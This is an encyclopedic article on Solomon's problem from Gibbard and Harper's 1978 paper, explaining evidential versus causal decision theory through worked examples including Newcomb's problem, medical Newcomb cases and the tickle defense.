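# Solomon's problem, Gibbard and Harper's case against evidential decision theory

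## Two rules for choosing, before 1978

Solomon's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978, in the paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". A king wants to send for another man's wife. Sending for her would be evidence that he lacks charisma, and kings without charisma tend to face revolts, but it would not cause a revolt.

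Philosophers use the case to distinguish two rules for choosing. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person should pick the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should pick the act they expect to cause the best results, and ignore what the act merely reveals. The evidential rule, a famous puzzle for it, and a case very close to the king's were all in print by 1969, before Gibbard and Harper's paper.

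### Expected utility and Jeffrey's rule

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the student these:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

The student notices that not studying is better whether she passes or fails, because she has more fun, so she decides not to study. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that one should choose an act if it is better in every possible state and does not affect which state occurs. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes.

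Calculating expected utility corrects her reasoning. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she does not. Then studying has an expected utility of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

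That sum uses a different probability of passing for each act. In the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, each state of the world has a single probability, which stays the same whatever the person does. A student who follows Savage has to redescribe her problem using states that her studying cannot touch. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's rule weighs each state by its probability given the act:

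des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A and S)

Here des(A) is the desirability of act A, the sum runs over all possible states S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the person does A. Later writers call this rule EDT.

Jeffrey's rule has several attractions. James M. Joyce, in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, notes that the sum comes out the same however one divides the world into states. The formula also contains no notion of cause, which Jeffrey regarded as one of its main virtues. Probability has a clean mathematical definition, unlike causation, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drive the word "cause" out of philosophy, according to the textbook chapter. Finally, anyone who rejects the rule must sometimes pick an act while admitting that another available act is more desirable, which seems odd.

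In the student's case, studying is both good news about the exam and a means of passing it, so nobody has to ask which of the two matters. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. A conditional probability like P(S | A) measures this kind of evidence, whether or not A influences S.

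### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle in which the difference between the two rules is worth a million dollars. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, had devised it, and Nozick heard it from a mutual acquaintance in 1963. Nozick's essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", appeared in a volume in honor of the philosopher Carl Hempel. In it, he admitted that he was dissatisfied with his own attempts at a solution.

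One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the second box or take both. Before the person chooses, a being with a superb record of predicting such choices predicts what the person will do. The being puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the person will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the person will take both or flip a coin. The person knows all of this.

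| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box applies Jeffrey's rule. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work it out for a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, counting each dollar as one unit of utility. Taking one box gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both gives (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000. With accuracy p, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

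The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. By the time of the choice, the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the chooser does will change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The textbook chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the second box and wants the chooser to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both. The chooser therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and Jeffrey's rule goes against that advice.

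Schmidtz and Wright try a different table, with "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken" as the two columns. Neither act dominates in this table, because taking one box is better if the predictor is correct and taking both is better if it is mistaken. Jeffrey's rule gives the same values with either table, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The dominance argument works only with the original table, so its defenders need a reason to prefer those columns. Their reason is that the choice has no causal influence on what the predictor predicted, though it does help determine whether the prediction was correct.

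One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. Many people find this decisive. Two-boxers answer that the winners got rich because of what was already in the boxes when they chose. As the textbook chapter points out, people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. After more than fifty years, philosophers have reached no consensus.

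The dispute gave the two rules their modern form. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow describes EDT as choosing the action that gives the best news about the world, and CDT as choosing the action that does the most to improve it. On the usual reading, EDT favors taking one box and CDT favors taking two. Robert Stalnaker sketched an early form of CDT in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, later published as Stalnaker (1980). He proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability that the outcome would follow if the person did the act. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper built their two kinds of expected utility, V and U, on this contrast. Stalnaker also saw that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. In his view, this is no reason to regret the choice, because a different choice would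 have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

### Nozick's common-cause cases

Newcomb's problem is science fiction, and people have different intuitions about it, so Nozick looked for cases with the same structure in which the right answer would be clear.

The most important of them concerns an inherited disease. Schmidtz and Wright retell it with named characters. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom, but not which. Stu died of a heritable disease, and Tom did not. Stu's family also carries a heritable tendency toward an academic life. Joe must choose between becoming an academic and an athlete, and other things being equal he would rather be an academic. But he reasons that if he goes into athletics, Stu is less likely to be his father, and so Joe is less likely to get the disease.

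Suppose the academic career is worth 5 units more to Joe than the athletic one, and escaping the disease is worth 100. Suppose also that Stu is 90 percent likely to be the father if Joe becomes an academic, and 10 percent likely if he becomes an athlete. By Jeffrey's rule, the academic life scores 5 + (0.1 × 100) = 15 and the athletic life scores 0.9 × 100 = 90, so Joe should become an athlete. Yet he is 5 units better off as an academic whether his father is Stu or Tom. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to become an athlete on these grounds, since his career cannot change who his father is.

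Joe's parentage is what philosophers call a common cause, a factor that produces both an act and an outcome, so that the two tend to occur together though neither causes the other. Cases like this are now called medical Newcomb problems. In them, the act is a symptom of a condition that also causes harm, but the act does not cause the harm. The best-known example uses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in 1959, that smoking might not cause lung cancer and a gene might incline people to both. Fisher was wrong about smoking, but his hypothesis makes a clear example.

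In *Chapter 4: Decision*, a later return to the subject, Jeffrey gives figures that show how such a correlation arises. Suppose 30 percent of people have the bad version of the gene. Of those, 90 percent smoke and 20 percent get cancer. Of everyone else, 50 percent smoke and 1 percent get cancer. Within each group, smoking makes no difference to the risk. In a population of 1,000, 270 of the 620 smokers then have the bad gene, compared with only 30 of the 380 non-smokers. About 9.3 percent of the smokers will get cancer, against 2.5 percent of the non-smokers, entirely because a larger share of the smokers have the bad gene.

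Jeffrey then considers a smoker who enjoys smoking but fears cancer much more. While the smoker is unsure about the gene, quitting scores 1.8 units higher than continuing. Continuing would score 4.2 units higher if the smoker became certain of having the bad gene, and 4.96 units higher if the smoker became certain of having the good one. So the rule favors quitting, although the smoker knows that learning which gene they have would reverse the recommendation either way. In the exam case there was a good reason to distrust dominance, since studying changed the odds of passing, but that reason doesn't apply here.

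In one of Nozick's two further cases, two brothers face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. A gene disposes its carriers to the selfish, dominant act. One brother's selfish act is evidence that he has the gene, which is evidence that his brother has it, which is evidence that his brother will act selfishly too. Nozick observed that the evidence weakens with each step. He admitted wavering over the other case, which involved a vaccine. For a moment the example seemed to work too well, and he wondered whether one should choose the non-dominant act there after all.

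Nozick drew from these cases a rule about when to trust each principle. In a 1963 dissertation, Nozick had suggested relying on dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that their probabilities are the same whichever act one chooses, but had some reservations even then because of Newcomb's example. The 1969 essay bases the rule on influence instead. Dominance misleads when the act influences the state, as in the exam case, and Nozick faulted Savage for allowing it there. Jeffrey's rule misleads if act and state are correlated without influence. Nozick conceded that this argument relied heavily on the word "influence" without defining it.

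The disease case also has a flaw, which Nozick was the first to notice. Joe *prefers* the academic life. If a tendency toward that life runs in Stu's family, Joe's preference should be as strong a sign of it as his choice would be. Becoming an athlete to avoid the disease would therefore not make him any less likely to carry the tendency. For the example to work, the tendency must show in people's decisions but not in their preferences. Anyone who decides against the academic life must also be unlikely to have it, even if they decide purely on the basis of the expected-utility calculation. Nozick was not sure that anyone could fill in those details coherently. He raised this worry in a footnote, which contains the basic idea of what philosophers later called the tickle defense of EDT.

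Whether or not the examples are flawed, Nozick used them to challenge one-boxers. He thought it clear that the person in the vaccine case and the brother in the gene case should ignore the probabilities and choose the dominant act. One-boxers therefore have to explain what difference justifies following dominance in those cases but not in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky gave one answer in 2010.

Nozick warned that if a one-boxer can't name a difference between Newcomb's problem and the cases compared with it, it does not follow that one should take both boxes, because Newcomb's problem is still less clear than those cases. Anyone who presses the comparison has to explain why the other cases are obvious and Newcomb's problem is not, and that explanation might be the difference the one-boxer was looking for. Nozick suggested one. The being put the million in the box because of what it believed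 the chooser would do, so any explanation of why the money is there has to mention the chooser's act, whereas an explanation of who Joe's father is doesn't have to mention Joe's career. Nozick thought this might be why people still feel that taking one box somehow causes the money to be there, even when they accept that it doesn't.

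## Gibbard and Harper's case of King Solomon, 1978

Nozick had wanted an example with the structure of Newcomb's problem in which the right answer is obvious, but he had trouble with his own examples. Gibbard and Harper's example is about a king who is tempted to commit an injustice. They presented a much shorter version of their paper at a congress of logicians and philosophers of science in London, Ontario, in August 1975. A longer draft, Gibbard and Harper (1976), circulated the following January as a discussion paper at Northwestern University. The paper was published in 1978 and reprinted as Gibbard and Harper (1981).

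### David and Solomon

Before Solomon's case, Gibbard and Harper present one about his father, King David. David wants Bathsheba, the wife of Uriah, but fears that sending for her would provoke a revolt. He reasons that there will either be a revolt or not, and that either way he would rather have Bathsheba, so he should send for her. David makes the exam student's mistake, since sending for Bathsheba might cause the revolt.

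To use dominance properly, David would have to describe his situation by what would happen if he did each thing. There might be a revolt whatever he did, or no revolt whatever he did, and in both of those states he does better by sending for Bathsheba. But there might be a revolt only if he sent for her, and then he does better by abstaining. Neither act dominates, so David has to weigh the probabilities. If he thinks it likely enough that sending for her would cause a revolt, he should abstain.

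Solomon is in a similar position, except that he has read some psychology and political science and learned that kings have one of two personality types, charismatic or uncharismatic. A king's charisma depends on his genes and early childhood, and nothing he does as an adult can change it. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely face successful revolts. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often lose their thrones to revolts. Their sneaky, ignoble bearing causes these revolts, not their unjust acts. Solomon does not know which type he is, but he knows that sending for another man's wife is unjust.

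Both kings can therefore accept that kings who act this way lose their thrones more often than kings who don't. David's act may cause a revolt, but in Solomon's case a lack of charisma causes both the act and the revolt, so abstaining would not protect him.

Retellings sometimes name the woman in Solomon's case as Bathsheba, but Gibbard and Harper mention only another man's wife. The biblical Bathsheba, the subject of the essay *Bathsheba the Kingmaker*, is Solomon's mother. *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, a later online discussion, makes another common but more important change by saying that uncharismatic leaders are prone to sleep with other men's wives in particular. In the original they are prone to injustice in general, and Solomon has to infer from the act's injustice that it would be a bad sign. Gibbard and Harper also tie charisma to how kings act.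 They don't say whether merely wanting the woman is a sign of anything, which matters for the tickle defense.

### V and U

Gibbard and Harper open by saying that it is rational for people facing a major decision to ask what would happen if they performed each of the acts they are considering. The answers are counterfactuals of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen", which Gibbard and Harper abbreviate as A □→ O.

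A counterfactual differs from an ordinary "if" sentence about what is the case. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, illustrates this with two sentences from Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did" is clearly acceptable, because we know that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have" is much more doubtful, because accepting it would require believing in something like a second gunman standing by. Conditional probability corresponds to the first kind of sentence, but Gibbard and Harper hold that a decision-maker needs the second.

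They accordingly define two quantities. D(O) is the desirability of outcome O, and each sum runs over the possible outcomes:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V is the quantity given by Jeffrey's rule, and under EDT people should maximize it. Under this version of CDT, they should instead maximize U, which measures how well they can expect A to bring about what they want.

The two usually agree, and the paper contains a short proof of when they do. Fusco sets out the proof in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. The proof uses two assumptions about counterfactuals. The first is that if A □→ O is true and the person does A, then O happens. The second is that either A □→ O or A □→ not-O is true.

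Now suppose that the person does A. If A □→ O is true, O happens, by the first assumption. If A □→ O is false, then A □→ not-O is true, by the second, and so O does not happen. Among the cases where the person does A, then, A □→ O is true in exactly those where O happens. This gives

P(A □→ O | A) = P(O | A)

Suppose also that A □→ O is probabilistically independent of A, so that learning that one will do A does not change the probability of the counterfactual. Then P(A □→ O) equals P(A □→ O | A), which equals P(O | A). U and V therefore have the same weights, so they are equal.

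The student in the exam case meets this condition if her decision to study gives her no evidence about whether she would pass if she studied. Solomon doesn't meet it, because sending for the woman would give him evidence that he is uncharismatic, and it is probably true of an uncharismatic king that if he sent for her, there would be a revolt. So the act raises the probability of that counterfactual.

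### An example with numbers

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Gibbard and Harper. Keeping the throne is worth 100 to Solomon and having the woman is worth 10. The probability of a successful revolt is 0.9 if the king is uncharismatic and 0.1 if he is charismatic, whether or not he sends for the woman. Solomon starts out 50 percent confident that he is uncharismatic. He would be 80 percent confident given that he sends for her, and 20 percent given that he abstains.

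If he knew his type, his expected utilities would be these:

| | Uncharismatic | Charismatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sends for her | 20 | 100 |
| Abstains | 10 | 90 |

For V, each row gets its own probabilities:

V(send) = (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 100) = 36

V(abstain) = (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 90) = 74

For U, both rows get the probabilities he has beforehand, since neither act would change his type:

U(send) = (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 100) = 60

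U(abstain) = (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 90) = 50

EDT recommends that Solomon abstain, while CDT recommends that he send for the woman. EDT would recommend sending for her only if she were worth more than 48 to him, almost half as much as his throne.

Sending has an advantage of 10 under U even if Solomon's probability of being uncharismatic isn't 50 percent. If that probability is p, his probability of keeping the throne is 0.9 − 0.8p whichever act he chooses. U(abstain) is 100 times that, and U(send) is 10 more.

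V is higher for abstaining (74) than for sending (36) only because the two values are calculated from different states of belief. Once Solomon has decided to send, he is 80 percent confident that he is uncharismatic, so sending looks to be worth 36, and abstaining would have been worth 26. If he decides to abstain, he is only 20 percent confident that he is uncharismatic, so abstaining looks to be worth 74, and sending would have been worth 84. He therefore thinks sending is better by 10 both before he decides and after either decision.

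David's case is a good control. Suppose that his probability of revolt is 0.74 if he sends for Bathsheba and 0.26 if he abstains, the same as Solomon's, but that sending for her causes the increase. V(send) is again 36 and V(abstain) is again 74. This time U(send) and U(abstain) are also 36 and 74, provided that David's choice isn't also evidence about how his subjects would react. Because the two kings have the same conditional probabilities and the same desires, V must rank their options the same way, but U can rank abstaining higher for David and sending higher for Solomon.

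### Avoiding bad news

Gibbard and Harper think it would be irrational for Solomon to abstain. Sending for the woman would give him the bad news that he is probably uncharismatic, but it would not make him uncharismatic, because that was settled in his childhood. Abstaining would spare him the news without changing how charismatic he is, and he would give up something he wants. Fusco gives a more everyday example of the same reasoning. Going to a therapist is evidence that a person suffers from anxiety, but that is no reason for an anxious person to stay away.

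A defender of EDT can answer that this begs the question, since V was always meant to measure good news and it would be strange to complain that it does. But even that defender can see that Solomon gives up 10 units by abstaining. Like Jeffrey's smoker, he knows that finding out his type would favor going ahead, whichever type he is. If he abstains, a better opinion of his chances is poor compensation for the 10 units, because the chances themselves are the same.

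Even if sending for the woman is rational, it is unjust by stipulation. The example depends on this, because the injustice makes the act a sign of poor charisma. "Rational" here means only that the act serves Solomon's actual desires, and the figures leave out the interests of the woman and her husband. If Solomon disliked acting unjustly by more than 10 units, U would favor abstaining too, and for a respectable reason. Readers who feel that Solomon should leave the woman alone could be responding to either the revolt or the injustice. The medical versions of the problem don't have this complication, which may be one reason later writers often prefer them.

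### The same structure as Newcomb's problem

Gibbard and Harper then claim that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's:

| | Solomon | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Already settled | Whether he is charismatic | Whether the million is in the box |
| Better act in either case | Sending | Taking both boxes |
| What that act is evidence of | He lacks charisma | The box is empty |
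| Favored by V | Abstaining | Taking one box |
| Favored by U | Sending | Taking both boxes |

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs the calculation with desirabilities of 0 for nothing, 10 for the thousand, 100 for the million and 101 for both. Let m be the probability that the million is in the box. The million is already there or not, so on Gibbard and Harper's view m is the same for both acts. U is 100m for taking one box and 101m + 10(1 − m) for taking both. Taking both therefore has the higher U by 10 − 9m, which is at least 1 for any m. Gibbard and Harper endorse taking both even if the predictor never makes a mistake.

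The comparison is most useful against the argument that one-boxers end up rich. Gibbard and Harper agree that they do, and conclude that if someone is good at predicting people and pays them well for being irrational, irrational people will do well. This reply can sound like an excuse in Newcomb's problem, but a similar argument could be made for abstaining in Solomon's. In the example above, 74 percent of the kings who abstain keep their thrones, compared with 26 percent of those who send for the woman. Few people would conclude that abstaining is a good way to stay in power, since most of the kings who abstained were charismatic to begin with. A one-boxer who agrees about the kings needs to explain why the rich one-boxers are any different.

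Solomon's case differs from Newcomb's problem at least in degree. Charisma is only weakly correlated with what kings do, and some charismatic kings will send for other men's wives. Newcomb's predictor is almost always right, and in some versions is always right. The main objections to Gibbard and Harper's formula rely on this difference.

### Which counterfactuals?

U depends on how one evaluates sentences like "if I were to abstain, there would be a revolt". Gibbard and Harper use what philosophers call a non-backtracking reading, in which one keeps the past as it is, imagines a different act, and asks what would follow. An uncharismatic Solomon would still be uncharismatic if he abstained.

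Ordinary English also allows the other reading. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper defending the one-box choice, takes an example from Kent Bach about a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep and got up today at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. If Solomon reasoned like that, he could say "if I were to abstain, I would have to be the charismatic sort, and so I would probably keep my throne". His U would then be like his V. Critics disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about the truth and probability of such sentences the year their paper came out.

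*Two-boxing is irrational* concedes that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate which reading they mean, and bases its own argument on aims rather than English usage. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to get a thousand dollars, and believes that people who take one box get a million. So the aim can't be to get the most money. The only aim left is to get more than one *would* have got by taking one box. The paper argues that an aim of this kind can justify an act only if it leads to a further aim that can be stated without a "would". Its example is a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. If he thinks the rival would have made a million, he has an ordinary aim, to make more than a million, and can choose between deals on that basis. The two-boxer could also expect to achieve any such ordinary aim by taking just one box.

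Two-boxers can reject the principle with some reason, because it rules out comparing what an act gets with what the alternative would have got, and CDT is about that comparison. The principle also has less force in Solomon's case. If he sends for the woman he will have her, and if he abstains he won't. Having her is an ordinary aim that can be stated without "would", and only one of the acts achieves it. The objection applies in Newcomb's problem because everything at stake there is money, so a two-boxer's thousand is just part of a disappointing total. One could press it against Solomon by insisting that he cares only about some overall quantity of satisfaction, but that adds to the story.

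Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't give the answer they want. They define a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold given one act just when it would hold given the other. In Dorst's counterexample, a person is deciding whether to make their only ever trip to the zoo today. Consider the state "one year ago, I was one year away from going to the zoo". This state would have held if the person went today, but not if they stayed at home. So by the definition it depends causally on today's choice, even though it is a state from last year.

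This is a fair objection to the definition. It is weaker against the two examples, because the zoo sentence is grammatically about last year but really about today, which isn't true of claims about a king's upbringing or the contents of a box.

Dorst's second argument uses a common way of evaluating counterfactuals, which is to look at the possible situations, or "worlds", where the "if" part is true and which are otherwise most similar to the actual one. Dorst says that a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all similar worlds, since otherwise it is hard to see why anyone should trust the prediction in this one. In the extreme case, the predictor is right in every nearby world. The million is then there in the nearest world where the person takes one box, but not in the nearest world where the person takes both. U is 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both, so by Gibbard and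 Harper's own formula the person should take one box.

A natural reply to Dorst's argument is that a predictor can be right in the vast majority of nearby worlds and still be wrong in the nearest one where the person chooses differently. If similarity means keeping the past the same up to the moment of choice, the prediction stays the same in that world and turns out false. Solomon's case supports this reply. Sending for the woman is strong evidence of a revolt because of the common cause, but nobody has to believe that abstaining would prevent the revolt. The reply is harder to defend when the predictor could not be wrong, because then either the past must be different in the imagined world or the predictor must be fallible there, and it isn't obvious which. Dorst's argument is therefore a real challenge to the "same structure" claim for perfect predictors, but it does little to undermine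 the verdict about Solomon.

### Repairing the formula

Another problem is that the formula assumes, in Solomon's case and every other, that there is always a fact about what would happen. David Lewis objected that if nobody flips a fair coin, it is odd to insist that it definitely would have landed heads, or definitely would have landed tails. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong if there is no such fact. Suppose someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, both have probability zero, so U is zero and the theory permits buying the bet.

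Lewis's repair was to work with what the *chances* would be. The agent lists the hypotheses about how outcomes depend on their acts, works out how good each act is under each hypothesis, and averages the results, weighted by their present confidence in the hypotheses. Solomon has two hypotheses. Whatever he does, the chance of revolt is 0.9 if he is uncharismatic and 0.1 if he is charismatic. The columns of Solomon's table already match these hypotheses, so the answers are still 60 and 50.

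This also makes the dispute over what English counterfactuals mean much less important. Gallow explains that Brian Skyrms thought ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to base a theory on, and used the factors outside a person's influence as his hypotheses. He was willing to accept Gibbard and Harper's theory as long as its counterfactuals described what would happen with those factors held fixed. Harper came to a similar view, that decision theory can use conditional chances without settling what counterfactuals mean, which philosophers and linguists still dispute.

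Gibbard and Harper's formula uses only probabilities, desirabilities and "would". Skyrms's repair reintroduces the notion of cause that Jeffrey had been pleased to do without, because the king must know which factors he cannot influence before he can set up the problem. Solomon can easily meet this condition, since he knows from his books that nothing he does now will change his charisma.

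## The tickle defense and its critics, 1980 to 2026

Gibbard and Harper assume that Solomon would learn something about his charisma by sending for the woman. The tickle defense of EDT replies that he may know this already. If uncharismatic kings act unjustly because they have stronger unjust desires, Solomon got the bad news when he noticed his desire for her (the "tickle") and how strong it was. He learns nothing more by acting on it, so EDT gives him no reason to abstain. Nozick had the basic idea in a 1969 footnote, and philosophers developed it in the early 1980s.

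### What Solomon learns from his desire

The defense depends on screening off. A known fact screens off an act from an outcome when, given that fact, the act tells us nothing more about the outcome. An imaginary population of 800 kings shows how a desire could do this:

| | Uncharismatic | Charismatic | Share uncharismatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire, sends | 315 | 35 | 90% |
| Strong desire, abstains | 45 | 5 | 90% |
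| Weak desire, sends | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Weak desire, abstains | 35 | 315 | 10% |

As in the earlier example, half of the kings are uncharismatic, including 80 percent of those who send and 20 percent of those who abstain. But among kings with a strong desire, 90 percent are uncharismatic whether they send or not. If Solomon knows that his desire is strong, V(send) is 28 and V(abstain) is 18, so EDT favors sending by 10, as CDT does.

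The desire doesn't have to screen off the act completely. With the original payoffs,

V(send) = 100 − 80 × P(uncharismatic | send)

V(abstain) = 90 − 80 × P(uncharismatic | abstain)

so EDT recommends sending once the gap between the two probabilities falls below 10/80, or 0.125. The gap starts at 0.6. Suppose that Solomon has noticed his desire, and would be 80 percent confident of being uncharismatic if he sent and 70 percent if he abstained. The act is still bad news, but V(send) is 36 and V(abstain) is 34, so he should send. The desire has to remove about four fifths of the original gap.

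Alex Mennen made this defense of Solomon in the 2011 forum post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, without having seen it in the literature. Mennen argued that even if Solomon holds back for fear of a revolt, he would still have sent for the woman if he had had nothing to fear. Solomon can infer this from facing the dilemma at all, so he should already think that he is probably uncharismatic.

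One commenter objected that wanting to sleep with another man's wife is not the same evidence as doing it, and mentioned the public reaction to Jimmy Carter's *Playboy* interview. The commenter allowed that the argument would work if Solomon's desire implied that he would act on it without other disincentives, and Mennen adopted that wording. The objection matters even more for Gibbard and Harper's version, which connects charisma with unjust acts and not with any particular desire. Perhaps both types of king feel the same temptation, but the charismatic ones have more scruples. Then Solomon can't infer from his desire for the woman whether he is charismatic. He has to ask how much the injustice bothers him, which he can also find out by introspection.

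Another commenter, benelliott, suggested a version in which introspection doesn't help. Charismatic kings feel tempted but eventually find a reason not to act, while uncharismatic kings worry about their thrones but eventually find a reason to think acting is safe. Charisma then shows only in the conclusion a king reaches, so EDT again recommends that Solomon abstain. A later reply questioned whether this makes sense for an ideally rational king, since a personality trait should not change his conclusion if his beliefs and preferences stay the same.

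### Eells's metatickle defense

Ellery Eells had built a general defense of EDT on that assumption, most fully in the 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. Eells replaced the felt desire with a "metatickle", a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the argument in probabilities. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the outcome and T the metatickle.

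Eells first assumes that C leads rational people to do A only by giving them beliefs and desires in light of which A is the best act. Once T is given, C makes no further difference to whether they do A:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

The table of kings meets this condition. Seven eighths of the kings with a strong desire send for the woman, whether or not they are charismatic.

Next, Eells assumes that the agent knows T. Independence works in both directions, so if C makes A no more likely, A is no evidence of C. And since A was evidence of S only because it was evidence of C,

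P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

V now has the same weights as U, and EDT agrees with CDT.

An agent's beliefs about what he will do change as he deliberates. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) summarizes how Eells handled this. The agent calculates which act is best, leans toward it, treats that leaning as new evidence, and calculates again until nothing changes. Solomon might begin by leaning toward abstaining, which is a sign of charisma. The more he learns about his charisma from this leaning, the less he can learn from the act itself. Eells argued that by the end of the process, the act is no longer evidence of anything it doesn't cause. Solomon would then have only the woman to consider, and he would send for her.

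The same argument leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells thought that whatever the predictor relied on must affect a rational chooser's decision through the chooser's beliefs and desires. A chooser who knows those beliefs and desires can estimate whether the million is there before touching a box, a position benelliott compared to looking into transparent boxes. The estimate is then the same for both acts, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

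Mennen wasn't convinced, because the prediction depends on the chooser's final decision, and an early inclination may not screen that off completely. The payoffs make this a serious difficulty, because EDT takes both boxes only if the gap between the two probabilities of finding the million is below 0.001. The corresponding threshold for Solomon is 0.125. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the gap starts at 0.8, so introspection has to remove nearly all of it. A moderately self-aware Solomon could therefore send for the woman while an equally self-aware chooser in Newcomb's problem still took one box.

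Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes. Mennen asked what the point of avoiding CDT was if you took both boxes anyway, and Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint the year before.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and one-boxing, uses the defense only for the medical cases. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which uses the smoking example with a lesion in place of the gene. Ahmed thinks the smoker should clearly smoke, and that EDT also recommends smoking if the lesion works through desires the smoker can detect. Such cases therefore can't show which theory is right. But in Newcomb's problem, Ahmed holds, nobody has any evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who faces it. Introspection then gives the chooser no useful evidence, and the act remains excellent evidence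 about the million. This directly answers Nozick's challenge to one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from the common-cause cases.

### Kings who don't know their own minds

David Lewis accepted much of the defense in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory". He grants that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). But he thinks decision theory should also say what a *partly* rational agent ought to do. Something besides beliefs and desires might influence such an agent's choices, or the agent might be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before acting. Solomon, for example, might not discover how badly he wants the woman until he gives the order.

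Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice is demanding. CDT requires probabilities for causal hypotheses, and real people may not be able to supply those either. Huttegger wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and treats who can follow them as a separate question. Introspection also needn't be conscious. Stalnaker pointed out that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs.

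A reply to Mennen's post defends introspection differently. If God promised Solomon that he would keep his throne, Solomon would act on his preferences, so he must know what he wants. It would be odd if he could use that knowledge in this situation but not in the original one.

These replies make Lewis's partly rational king look less typical, but they don't help him. CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on how much he has learned about himself, because sending is better by 10 whatever his probability of being uncharismatic. EDT's recommendation changes when the gap crosses 0.125. Eells agreed that less sophisticated agents should be able to use a decision theory, so it is hard to dismiss Lewis's objection as a matter of idealization.

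### Causes that act on reasoning

For Solomon's case, benelliott imagined Lewis's other possibility, an influence that bypasses beliefs and desires. The most natural candidate for this influence is the agent's decision rule. Perhaps uncharismatic kings tend to follow CDT and charismatic kings EDT.

Both Eells and Ahmed considered common causes that work by influencing which decision rule a person uses, and rejected them. Eells argued that rationality determines which rule a rational person uses, so the common cause can't. Ahmed argued that any realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard that smoking was a sign of it. For those people, CDT and EDT lead to the same choice, so the lesion can't be working by making them prefer one rule to the other.

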